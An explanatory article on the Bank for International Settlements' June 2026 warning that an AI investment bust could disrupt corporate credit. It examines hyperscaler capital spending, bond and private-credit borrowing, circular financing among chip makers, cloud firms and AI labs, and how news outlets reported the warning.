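# The Bank for International Settlements' June 2026 warning about an AI investment bust

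## What the BIS said about AI in June 2026

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is a bank for central banks, based in Basel, Switzerland. On 28 June 2026 it published its review of the world economy, the *Annual Economic Report 2026*. In it, BIS economists questioned whether the boom in spending on artificial intelligence (AI) could last, and listed its sustainability as one of four "pressure points", alongside inflation, financial fragility and public debt. They added that an AI bust, meaning a sharp and lasting fall in AI investment and in the value of AI companies, could disrupt corporate credit much as the crises of 2008 and March 2020 did. The comparison with 2008 made headlines the same day.

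### The bank and its report

The BIS was founded in 1930 and its shareholders are central banks. They deposit reserves with it, their governors meet there regularly, and its economists research questions that concern them. The BIS describes itself as a hub for central banks and for the authorities that regulate and supervise finance. It regulates nobody itself. Committees that meet there agree on standards for banks, the best known of which are the Basel III capital rules, but a standard binds a bank only after the bank's own country adopts it. The BIS cannot make Microsoft build fewer data centres or make a credit fund hold more cash, and it sets no country's interest rate. Lichtenberg (2026), the business editor of *Fortune*, overstated its position somewhat in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* when he called it the financial system's "most authoritative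 watchdog". Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) describes it more accurately as "a top forum".

BusinessWorld explained in 2025 that the BIS's annual report is seen as a gauge of central bankers' thinking because top policymakers regularly meet at the bank in Basel. It is an imperfect gauge, since the Editorial ends with a note that its views are not necessarily those of the member central banks.

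The *Annual Economic Report* is the BIS's main yearly review of the world economy and the choices facing policymakers. The 2026 edition has an Editorial and three chapters (Mondo Visione, 2026). Nearly all the AI material is in Chapter I, *Progress and peril* (BIS, 2026), where AI and the financial weaknesses around it take up less than a third of the text. Chapter II covers high public debt and the growing role of non-banks in government bond markets. Chapter III, which the BIS released five days early, covers stablecoins and other digital forms of money.

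### The companies and the vocabulary

The argument involves five kinds of company and their lenders. Chip makers, such as Nvidia, supply the processors that run AI. Hyperscalers run the largest computing operations, partly for their own products and partly to rent out, and pay for most of the new data centres. The BIS counts Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as hyperscalers. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most advanced models and buy enormous amounts of computing power to do so. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that rent out AI computing power and usually carry more debt than the hyperscalers. Engineering and construction contractors build the data centres and their power supply. The lenders include banks, bond investors and private credit funds.

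These groups are loosely defined, even in the BIS's own work. The BIS counts five hyperscalers when it adds up their planned spending but seven in its chart of long-term debt, where it puts the neoclouds among "infrastructure providers". A similar chart in the launch speech includes nine. Two figures for "hyperscalers" may therefore cover different sets of companies.

A few financial terms recur throughout the subject:

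| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power equipment |
| Free cash flow | The cash a company has left after paying its running costs and its capex |
| Equity | Ownership of a company, usually in the form of shares |
| Leverage | The use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own funds would buy |
| Circular financing | A supplier takes a stake in a customer, which commits to buy the supplier's chips or computing power |
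| Special purpose vehicle | A separate legal entity that owns an asset, such as a data centre, and borrows against it |
| Shadow borrowing | BIS economists' name for obligations that act like debt but sit largely outside a company's balance sheet |
| Non-bank | A financial firm that is not a bank, such as a credit fund, hedge fund or insurer |
| Private credit | Loans that investment funds and other non-banks make and that do not trade on public markets |
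| Credit spread | The extra interest a borrower pays over a safe benchmark, chiefly as compensation for the risk of default |
| Credit default swap (CDS) | A contract that pays out if a borrower defaults; its price is a market gauge of that borrower's risk |

### A resilient year, then an energy shock

The BIS economists were writing about a year that had gone better than expected and then worse. In 2025 the United States raised its tariffs steeply, and forecasters cut their predictions for growth. Most of the expected damage did not occur. The average American tariff settled at about 10%, below the announced peak of more than 25%, companies rerouted trade, and firms absorbed part of the cost by accepting lower profits. AI-related investment also helped, adding roughly one percentage point to American growth in 2025 by some estimates cited by the BIS, and Asian exporters of chips and equipment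 benefited from the demand. Optimism about AI raised share prices, which supported household spending, and kept credit cheap.

In late February 2026 war broke out in Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. The closure removed more than 10 million barrels of crude oil a day, about 13% of normal world supply, compared with around 8% in the energy crises of the 1970s. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose by two thirds in under two weeks, to a peak of $120 a barrel. Share prices fell less than in similar earlier shocks and then recovered strongly. The BIS economists found that contrast "striking". They attributed it partly to hopes of a quick peace and confidence in AI-related spending, and suspected that markets had not fully priced in the risks.

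By the time of the launch, a ceasefire was in place and the strait was reopening. The four pressure points are what the BIS economists thought could still go wrong. The first is that inflation might persist after the oil price has fallen, because higher prices for fuel, fertiliser and plastics take time to pass through supply chains. The second is AI investment. The third is financial vulnerabilities: high share prices, low compensation for risk, indebted hedge funds and an opaque private credit market. The fourth is public debt, which in many countries is near its highest level since the years after the Second World War.

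These four dangers are connected. Persistent inflation could force central banks to raise interest rates, which would make the AI build-out more expensive to finance and government debt more expensive to service. The financial vulnerabilities would then make any fall in markets worse. AI is also part of those vulnerabilities, because AI companies and their suppliers account for much of the new leverage.

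### From spending to credit losses

The BIS wrote that AI has the potential to raise productivity significantly over the coming decade. Studies of single tasks, such as coding or customer support, often find that AI saves between 20 and 50% of the time, although most estimates of the productivity gain for whole economies are below 1%. BIS economists were worried, however, about the next few years.

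The five hyperscalers are on course to spend over a trillion dollars on AI capex in 2025 and 2026 together. Their commitments are outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, so some have borrowed. Each may believe that only a few companies with the best technology will capture the market, which gives it a reason to hurry. If they all build as though they will be among those few, the sector can build more than its customers will ever pay for. Disappointing revenue might then end the boom, as might a shortage of electricity, advanced chips or grid equipment, or a rise in interest rates.

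The effects would reach well beyond the hyperscalers. If they cut their orders, the contractors and infrastructure companies that borrowed to serve them would lose income and struggle to repay. Falling share prices would make households poorer and might lead them to spend less, first in the United States and then in other countries whose savers hold American shares. Lenders would reassess how safe companies are in general, and could charge more or stop lending to firms that have nothing to do with AI. Private credit funds matter here because they lend to many small and medium-sized businesses, and banks and insurers have money tied up with the funds.

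Parts of this had already happened by June 2026. The hyperscalers had borrowed, and the credit spreads of some AI firms had begun to widen, in the BIS's word, "somewhat". Private credit funds that sell to ordinary investors had met a rush of withdrawal requests, and some had sold assets to pay them. The BIS economists did not blame those requests on AI, and they reported no retreat by the hyperscalers. The steps in the chain from disappointment onwards describe what could happen.

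### "Exuberance" and "bust", but no "bubble"

In Chapter I, the BIS economists wrote of AI "exuberance", a "boom" and a possible "protracted investment bust", but they did not call the AI boom a "bubble" anywhere in the chapter's text. They used "mania" only in the customary names of the nineteenth-century canal and railway booms. The Editorial, the BIS's *From resilience to robustness?* (2026), does not use "bubble" either. Its strongest phrase is that the tension between risk appetite and economic risk "could unwind abruptly". The press release, the BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), uses the term "AI boom".

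The phrase "cascading defaults" does not appear in Chapter I either, which uses "cascading" only to describe the rising cost of energy and other inputs. The closest wording is in *The AI investment race*, a BIS staff paper published in July, after the headlines. Its network analysis suggests that stress in one firm "could cascade to others". The paper carries the usual notice that its views are those of its authors.

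The comparison with 2008 appears in a paragraph about the link between shares and corporate credit. The BIS observed that credit spreads tend to widen when share prices fall, but said that large, simultaneous falls in both markets "are rare". It gave two precedents, the Great Financial Crisis and the "dash for cash" of March 2020. In the first, which came to a head in 2008, large banks failed and lending suffered for years. In the second, investors rushed to sell even government bonds because of the pandemic, and central banks calmed the markets within weeks by buying on an enormous scale. The BIS warned that a repricing of risk now, whether set off by higher interest rates or an AI bust, "has the potential to be similarly disruptive ...".

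That is a serious statement from a central bankers' institution, but it is narrower than it looks in isolation. It concerns credit to companies and does not specify whether the disruption would last weeks or years. An AI bust is one of two possible triggers, and the BIS gave no date or probability for one. Its economists modeled a case in which AI disappoints, but they assumed the disappointment to see what would follow and did not estimate how likely it is. Judging whether an AI bust could freeze credit as those two crises did requires evidence about who lends to whom.

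News coverage left out some of this. The headline of The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) continued "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis". The article mentions higher interest rates as the alternative trigger, but not March 2020 or the word "rare". Crosman's (2026) headline, *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*, kept the "could" and fairly summarizes one passage, in which the BIS economists wrote that earlier technology booms had ended in recessions and that this one resembles them. Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business daily, put a "potential artificial intelligence bubble" first among the dangers it attributed to the BIS. The order follows the BIS's press release, whose summary opens with the sustainability of the AI boom, but "bubble" is the newspaper's word. Lichtenberg correctly wrote that the BIS "stops short of calling the AI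 boom a bubble outright", though a few paragraphs earlier he had himself referred to a "debt bubble" that higher interest rates might pop.

Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) stated that the AI boom had "dwarfed past bubbles", including the railways. This claim is presumably based on the BIS's chart of past booms, which shows how many times investment multiplied from its low point before each boom. For AI, the chart tracks only the hyperscalers' capex, while for the railway mania it tracks investment in Britain as a whole. A few fast-growing companies will nearly always outpace a national total on this measure, so the chart cannot show that the AI boom is larger relative to the economy.

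The second claim is that an AI downturn could become a faster crash than a traditional banking crisis. Wu (2026) reported this in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*, for the *South China Morning Post*, based on her interview with Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific. Zhang said that "any sort of correction" in the market could be much faster than in previous banking crises because the parts of the financial system are so interconnected. He was speaking of corrections in general, and the comparison is his, not a finding of Chapter I.

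Reuters gave an account much closer to the balance of the BIS report. In the version Hiru News carried, the opening sentence mentions public debt first, then financial fragilities, then the AI boom. Euronext published the story under a headline that also began with debt.

### The launch and the earlier warnings

Hernández de Cos, Maechler and Smets presented the report to journalists on 25 June, three days before publication (*BIS Media Briefing*, 2026). Pablo Hernández de Cos, the BIS's General Manager and a former governor of the Bank of Spain, introduced it again at the BIS's annual meeting in Basel on 28 June. In his speech there, *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026), he called AI "the most consequential technological advancement of our generation" and said its productivity gains would probably arrive eventually. He also said competition could make investment excessive, and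 that the boom might come to "an abrupt end with large macroeconomic consequences". His advice was to "balance optimism with caution".

Hernández de Cos spent far longer in the speech on public debt, and on the hedge funds that now trade so much of it, than on AI. The only probability he gave for a repeat of 2008 concerned severe stress in the market for US government bonds. He said such stress is about ten times more likely within three months when public debt is very high than when it is very low. The estimate does not take AI into account. According to Hiru News, he also spoke to reporters of the "urgency" of reducing public debt. He was more reserved about AI, and thought it would be "unwise" for now to prescribe how central banks should respond.

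The BIS had made a comparison with 2008 before. Its 2023 annual report warned of bank credit losses of a "similar order of magnitude" to those of the financial crisis if inflation stayed high for longer than expected (Fortune, 2023). Inflation fell in most countries, and losses on that scale did not occur. This does not discredit the 2026 warning, which rests on a different mechanism, but it shows that the BIS compares bad scenarios with 2008 as well as outcomes it expects.

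The BIS's earlier warnings about the AI boom had mostly concerned prices. In December 2025 it pointed out that gold and American shares were both rising steeply, for the first time in at least fifty years. The Nation Thailand's *BIS Issues First Alert in 50 Years Over Global 'Double Bubble' Risk* (2025) misreported this as the BIS's first alert in fifty years, though the BIS had issued other warnings in that time. Hyun Song Shin, then its head of research, said that gold was behaving like a speculative asset. The BIS was calmer about AI, noting that today's AI companies are generally profitable, unlike many dotcom companies, and Shin saw the main uncertainty in whether their investment would pay off. A month later, in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), BIS economists still judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate".

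By June the BIS had shifted its emphasis from share prices to what companies were building and how much they were borrowing to build it, and it had dropped the word "moderate". Hernández de Cos returned to the subject at a conference on 10 September. According to Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026), he said that AI was creating new risks to financial stability and that spending on its infrastructure was already large enough to influence the world economy. He also said that "the promise of AI is real." Industry forecasts at the time had global AI investment rising from about $500 billion to as much as $4 trillion by 2030.

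## How AI investment moved from cash to debt

The biggest American technology companies used to pay for nearly all their growth with cash from their businesses. Between 2021 and 2024 the five hyperscalers together borrowed an average of $28 billion a year, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*. In the summer of 2026 Amazon alone spent that much on capital expenditure roughly every five weeks. The companies are still very profitable, but their spending has grown much faster than their income, so they have turned to lenders.

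### The size of the boom

The BIS economists' figure in June was over a trillion dollars of AI capex by the five hyperscalers across 2025 and 2026. Four of the five now expect to spend nearly three quarters of that sum in 2026 alone. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the quarterly accounts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, leaving out Oracle. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and not far short of the $250 billion or so they spent in the whole of 2024. Their guidance, meaning their public forecasts of their own spending, rose during the year:

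| Company | 2026 capex, as forecast in January | As forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

The October total is slightly below July's because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, citing late deliveries of capacity by other companies. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald extrapolates that the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year, but no company has given such a number.

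These totals cover all capex, while the BIS counted only the AI-related part. The difference matters most at Amazon, which also builds warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

Technology companies used to need very little equipment for each dollar of sales. In 2024, the typical technology company spent 2.2% of its revenue on capex, the lowest share of any industry, according to the *Global Debt Report 2026* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A year later, some hyperscalers were spending more than ten times their own historical share of revenue, and a larger share than electricity and water utilities. On a similar measure, the BIS found that hyperscalers have risen far above the average since 2010 for all American non-financial companies.

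The OECD also collected analysts' forecasts for nine large technology companies, which totaled $4.1 trillion of capex from 2026 to 2030. It compared this with the roughly $3 trillion that all American non-financial companies invested in 2025. Because the AI figure covers five years, it averages about $820 billion a year, a little over a quarter of the American total. The forecasts may already be too low. They put the four largest companies' capex at $3.5 trillion over the five years, but if Fitzgerald is right about 2027, those companies will have spent about half of that in the first two.

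*Financing the AI boom*, the BIS bulletin of January 2026, has the most detailed estimates for the economy as a whole. By mid-2025 American spending on data centres, the equipment inside them and factories for chips and other hardware had reached about 1% of GDP. Adding all other business spending on computers and software brings the total to 5%, above the peak of the dotcom boom in 2000. The narrower category added an average of 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth over the three years after 2022, while all IT investment together accounted for almost half of growth in the most recent quarters. The June report's estimate of roughly one percentage point for 2025 seems closer to the broader category.

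All these numbers are rough. American statistics do not separate the equipment in data centres from other equipment, so the BIS economists assumed three dollars of equipment for every dollar of construction. Some of that equipment is imported and adds nothing to American output, so they warned that their growth figures may be too high. In July, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) put the narrow group at 0.8% of GDP in the United States and over 1% in Australia. The four companies' spending guidance for 2026 equals more than 2% of American GDP, but it includes spending in other countries and on things other than AI.

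### How a profitable company runs short of cash

Free cash flow can turn negative while profits hold up. Suppose a company's operations bring in $100 billion in cash in one year and 15% more each year after that. Its capex starts at $40 billion, doubles the next year, and nearly doubles again the year after.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 100 | 115 | 132 |
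| Capex | 40 | 80 | 150 |
| Free cash flow | 60 | 35 | −18 |
| Profit | 93 | 95 | 87 |

Profit barely moves because accountants spread the price of a server over its expected life, which Alphabet puts at six years, instead of deducting it all in the year of purchase. If everything the company buys lasts six years, each year it deducts a sixth of what it has bought so far, which is $40 billion by the first year, $120 billion by the second and $270 billion by the third. (The example leaves out tax and interest, and assumes the company had no older equipment.) In year 3 it therefore reports a profit of $87 billion but is $18 billion short of cash. It has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell new shares, and it needs still more cash if it wants to keep paying dividends. Even if it bought nothing in year 4, it would still have to deduct $45 billion from that year's profit.

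The real companies have followed much the same path. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall came partly from capex, but also from paying a European Commission fine and building up a stock of its own AI chips to sell.

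This happened sooner than analysts had expected. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026), in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, a study from the Spanish business school IESE, looked at forecasts from May, when analysts still thought Alphabet and Meta would narrowly cover their 2026 capex from operating cash. They expected Amazon to fall short, Microsoft to have plenty to spare and Oracle to spend about twice its operating cash.

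### Retained cash and bonds

Companies use retained cash first because it requires no lender and no interest payments. Over the year to September, the four companies as a group still generated slightly more cash from operations than they invested, so their need to borrow is less urgent than the quarterly figures suggest. But Amazon cannot use Microsoft's surplus, and some of the money the companies have raised must be for future spending, maturing debts or payments to shareholders.

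When large, well-known companies borrow, they mostly sell bonds. Meta sold $30 billion of them on a single day in October 2025, and investors offered to buy $125 billion. It agreed to pay 0.98 percentage points more on the 30-year bonds than the American government pays. Alphabet has sold a 100-year bond. Eufinger and Sakasai found that most of the hyperscalers' recent bonds run for five years or longer, which secures funding for multi-year building programmes.

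*Financing the AI boom* gives a standard argument for long-term debt, that it lets companies match their repayments to the long working life of a data centre. That is reasonable for the building, which may last decades. But by the bulletin's rule of thumb, the equipment inside makes up three quarters of the cost, and Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. A company that buys servers with a 30-year bond will have to replace them several times before it repays the bond.

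Estimates of how much AI companies have borrowed in this way differ widely, mainly because they cover different companies. The largest figure for 2025 comes from Aldasoro and colleagues, who used data they credited to the OECD. They wrote that AI firms raised $243 billion through bonds that year, up from $79 billion in 2023. These firms' share of all bonds sold by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%. The OECD's own count for its nine hyperscalers is $122 billion, which it says was 45% of the total for all technology companies. That total must therefore have been about $270 billion. The $243 billion figure is much closer to the total for all technology companies than to the hyperscaler count, so it probably includes many technology companies that are not building data centres.

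The latest forecast for 2026 comes from the Bank of England, whose twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, identified AI financing as one of the main concerns. The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Its list of hyperscalers adds SpaceX to the five companies on the BIS's list, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

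| Source | Companies counted | Bonds sold |
|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, using OECD data | "AI firms", probably most of the technology sector | $79bn in 2023, $243bn in 2025 |
| OECD | The BIS's five, Apple, IBM, Alibaba and Tencent | $122bn in 2025 |
| Eufinger and Sakasai | The BIS's five | $20bn in 2024, $109bn in 2025, $152bn by mid-May 2026 |
| Bank of England | The BIS's five and SpaceX | Over $305bn in 2026 (forecast) |

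Hyperscalers' borrowing is rising faster than the market expected. In January, Reuters' *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion* (2026) gave a forecast of $140 billion in bond issues by the five hyperscalers in 2026. They had passed that total by the middle of May.

Two estimates of AI-related debt's share of the bond market use different totals. The Bank of England's $305 billion is about 8% of this year's worldwide company sales of investment-grade bonds, the kind that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. That total includes bonds that replace old ones. Eufinger and Sakasai put AI-related debt at roughly 30% of the net new supply of investment-grade bonds in dollars, a much smaller total that counts only the increase in debt after repayments. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the $4 trillion in headlines about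 the Bank of England's report adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to the debt already issued.

Investors have bought this debt without much trouble so far. The OECD noted that the $122 billion sold in 2025 was at most 15% of what American non-financial companies with good ratings borrowed. It was less sure about the future. If the nine hyperscalers paid for half of their planned capex with bonds, their average annual sales would have to equal about 15% of what all the world's non-financial companies have sold in a typical recent year.

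### Private credit and share sales

Private credit funds make loans that bond investors are less comfortable making, such as those for half-built data centres that may not get electricity on time or may depend on a single tenant. A fund can negotiate terms for those risks directly with the borrower, and can renegotiate them later more easily than thousands of bondholders could. Smaller cloud companies without Microsoft's credit rating use these loans heavily, and some have pledged their chips as security, Investment Executive reported. Hyperscalers mostly borrow from private credit funds indirectly, through separate companies that own the data centres.

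According to *Financing the AI boom*, private credit funds had lent AI companies just over $200 billion by the end of 2025, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. That was nearly 8% of their outstanding loans. The paper counts companies as AI companies if PitchBook, a commercial database, lists them under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology. The average loan was $169 million, which would pay for only a small part of a large data centre. Much of the $200 billion has therefore probably gone to fairly ordinary software and cloud businesses, so the figure is a poor guide to how much construction private credit is funding.

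New lending has shifted much further towards AI. The OECD, using a different database, counted $59 billion of private credit deals with AI companies in 2025, almost seven times as much as in 2024. These made up 34% of the value of all private credit deals, up from 9% in 2024. The BIS, which counted the whole IT sector, found in June that direct lending funds had quadrupled their lending to the sector in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios.

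Established companies tend to turn to selling new shares last. The BIS economists argued in January that AI share prices were too volatile to make this a reliable way to raise money, and that new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. Young companies have less choice, and AI labs have raised most of their money from investors, including Microsoft, who took a share of the business. This funding is safer for everyone else because if a lab fails, its shareholders lose their money but no lender goes unpaid. The Bank of England expects the industry to need more money from all of these sources in 2027, according to Morningstar.

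### Why the BIS economists called the risks "moderate"

Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees wrote *Financing the AI boom*, number 120 in the BIS's series of short bulletins. They measured the boom and concluded that lenders and shareholders disagreed about it.

Private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. The loans ran for about the same time, 4.7 years against 4.8, and lenders required collateral about as often. *Financing the AI boom* found that the difference in rates remained insignificant after adjusting for the loan's size and length and the borrower's age and location. Lenders seemed to regard AI companies as average risks, while shareholders were paying prices that made sense only if those companies went on to earn exceptional profits. The paper concluded that either lenders were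 underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating the rewards.

A third possibility is that lenders and shareholders were both right. A lender gets back no more than the loan and interest however well the company does, while shareholders keep everything above that. A company with a small chance of enormous success can therefore have expensive shares and still be an ordinary borrower. The loans and the high valuations also largely involve different companies, since the loans went to thousands of mostly private businesses and the high valuations are those of listed giants. The evidence is better for the first half of the bulletin's conclusion, that lenders may be charging too little. The OECD argued that some AI debt carries a risk more like that of shares, because repayment depends on future profits from a new technology and the chips securing the loan may lose their value quickly.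 Lenders would normally want more than the average rate for that kind of risk.

The economists nevertheless judged the dangers to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, mainly because of the size of the boom. The increase in AI investment was about 1% of GDP, similar to the American shale oil boom and half the size of the dotcom boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP. Private credit funds also had limited exposure to AI. Only about a fifth of them lent to AI companies, and these loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. Most funds lock in their investors' money for as long as the loans last, so investors cannot all withdraw at once.

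Both points are weaker than they look. In the comparison with the dotcom boom, the 1990s figure covers all business investment in computing equipment and software, while the AI figure covers only the construction of data centres and factories. On the broader measure, the bulletin itself puts IT investment above its 2000 level, though a good part of that is routine software spending unrelated to AI. Some funds could also be far more exposed to AI than the 5% average. If four fifths of the funds lend nothing to AI companies and the average includes them, the rest must have about a quarter of their loans there.

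The bulletin warned that earlier investment booms had ended with growth falling by more than one percentage point on average, and that a crash in share prices could make the end of this one worse. Its spending estimates soon became outdated. The economists expected yearly American spending on data centres to rise by between $100 billion and $225 billion over five years. Between January and October, the four largest companies raised their worldwide capital spending plans for 2026 by $80 billion or more.

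### Strong borrowers and weak ones

A common reply to the BIS's warning is that the companies borrowing most can easily afford it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had very little debt for their size when the boom began, and they own some of the most profitable businesses in the world. The OECD called the hyperscalers' debt broadly manageable and the risk of a default minor for now. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October, "We can fund this plan." These companies could also restore their free cash flow by building less.

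They could not do it quickly. At the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its 2026 capex, and had another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun. Still, the reply is convincing for these four, and it is hard to think of a plausible case in which Microsoft fails to repay its bonds.

Oracle has a lower credit rating than the other hyperscalers, and its capex is about double its operating cash flow, so it depends on investors' willingness to keep lending. Investors have already become more nervous, and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt has risen steeply. Neoclouds have less to fall back on. They borrow against chips that lose value whenever Nvidia or AMD releases a better one, and a modest fall in demand could leave them unable to repay their loans. AI labs have no older business large enough to carry them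 through a bad year.

The financial strength of the largest companies does little to protect these weaker ones, which often earn their income from contracts with the larger companies. If Microsoft or Meta built less, its own finances would improve within a few months, but the companies that had borrowed to serve it would lose income.

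## Circular financing between chip makers, cloud companies and AI labs

Some of the money that AI labs spend on computing power comes from the companies that sell it. Nvidia, for example, owns part of OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips. In June 2026 the BIS described this circular financing as the most prominent part of a "complex web of private arrangements" linking hyperscalers, chip makers and labs. Critics worry that a supplier may be paying for its own sales, which would make demand for AI look stronger than it is. They also worry that if a lab fails, its supplier loses both an investment and a customer.

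### A worked example

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker's accounts then change as follows, leaving out tax and overheads:

| Step ($ billion) | Cash | Unsold chips | Stake in the lab | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the lab's shares | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
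| Makes the chips | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers the chips and receives payment | +10 | −3 | 0 | +10 | +7 |
| Total | −3 | 0 | +10 | +10 | +7 |

The table has no row for the lab's promise to buy the chips, because a company books revenue only when it delivers. Until then, the promise appears in headlines and perhaps in a note to the accounts.

At the end the chip maker has $3 billion less cash and a stake it values at $10 billion, and it reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit. Because the $10 billion it invested came back as payment for the chips, it would have finished in the same position if it had swapped the chips for the shares directly. Its true profit therefore depends on the value of the shares, and if they are worth only $3 billion, it has made nothing. American accounting rules offer some protection, since a company that overpays for a customer's shares should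 deduct the excess from its revenue, but nobody can be sure what shares in a private lab are worth.

The chip cost in the example is realistic. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so products it sold for $10 billion cost it about $2.5 billion to supply.

If the lab fails a year later and its shares become worthless, the chip maker writes off $10 billion. It has then reported a $7 billion profit followed by a $10 billion loss, for a total loss of $3 billion, the cost of making the chips. It also loses a customer. If the lab had planned to buy another $10 billion of chips every year, the chip maker's profit falls by $7 billion a year until it finds another buyer. This second loss soon exceeds the first, and the chip maker's shareholders will be hurt most if they had assumed the sales would continue.

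James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Fortune that Nvidia is "double exposed" in this way (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers are a third exposure. By October, it had promised them $390 billion to secure memory and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It can cancel or reschedule some of those orders, sometimes at a cost.

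Instead of investing, the chip maker can guarantee a loan to the lab. The lab borrows the $10 billion from a bank, and the chip maker promises to repay the bank if the lab cannot. The chip maker then ends the year with $7 billion more cash instead of $3 billion less. If the lab fails, the chip maker pays the bank $10 billion and is $3 billion down overall, the same loss as if it had invested. Until then, its accounts look healthier because the guarantee appears mainly in the notes.

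Circular deals take longer for cloud companies than for chip makers, because cloud companies sell computing time instead of chips. A cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab commits to rent computing power for several years. The cloud company adds the contract to its backlog, the value of signed business it has yet to deliver. It must build the data centre and buy the chips before it can book most of the revenue.

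A stake in an AI lab can also raise a company's reported profit without any sale, because existing shareholders may record a gain when new investors pay more for the lab's shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, Amazon's holding in Anthropic was the main reason for a $12.3 billion increase that Amazon reported in a single quarter. Nvidia (2026) recorded $23.7 billion of net gains on shares in the six months to July, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit, but only $1.8 billion in the following quarter. An AI bust would turn such gains into losses.

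### OpenAI and its suppliers

Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI has changed several times. In September 2025 the companies signed a letter of intent, which is usually non-binding, for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI built data centres. Nvidia told its shareholders that the partnership would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion had been "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported that Nvidia took a $30 billion stake instead.

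In August, Nvidia signed guarantees of up to $105 billion, covering part of the rent and electricity payments that an OpenAI affiliate will owe on 4.25 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Pike County, Ohio. Reports in July had put the figure at $250 billion. Each of the nine guarantees takes effect only when its phase of the site is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to do so in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. The guaranteed amounts then shrink over the 20-year leases, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia may also choose to support a further 3.8 gigawatts.

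Under these guarantees, unlike the one in the example, Nvidia's money would go towards rent and electricity if OpenAI defaulted, and none of it would return as payment for chips. Nvidia could therefore lose much more than the cost of making the chips. As of 25 October, it had made no payments under any of its guarantees, which together had a ceiling of $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

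In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, announced a deal that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. This amounts to a discount on the chips that AMD's existing shareholders pay for, because they end up owning a smaller share of the company. AMD spends no cash, and if OpenAI stops buying chips, it earns no more shares.

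Microsoft has the oldest of these arrangements. It has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and owned about 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. At that time, OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has already paid Microsoft large sums. In the accounts that capefearadvisors examined, about 81% of the cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing OpenAI's services, went to Microsoft.

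OpenAI agreed in 2025 to rent computing power from Oracle, reportedly for about $300 billion over five years from 2027. The deal involves no exchange of shares, and on its own it is an ordinary, though very large, contract between a supplier and a customer. But Oracle will need chips to fulfil it, and the likeliest supplier is Nvidia, which owns part of OpenAI.

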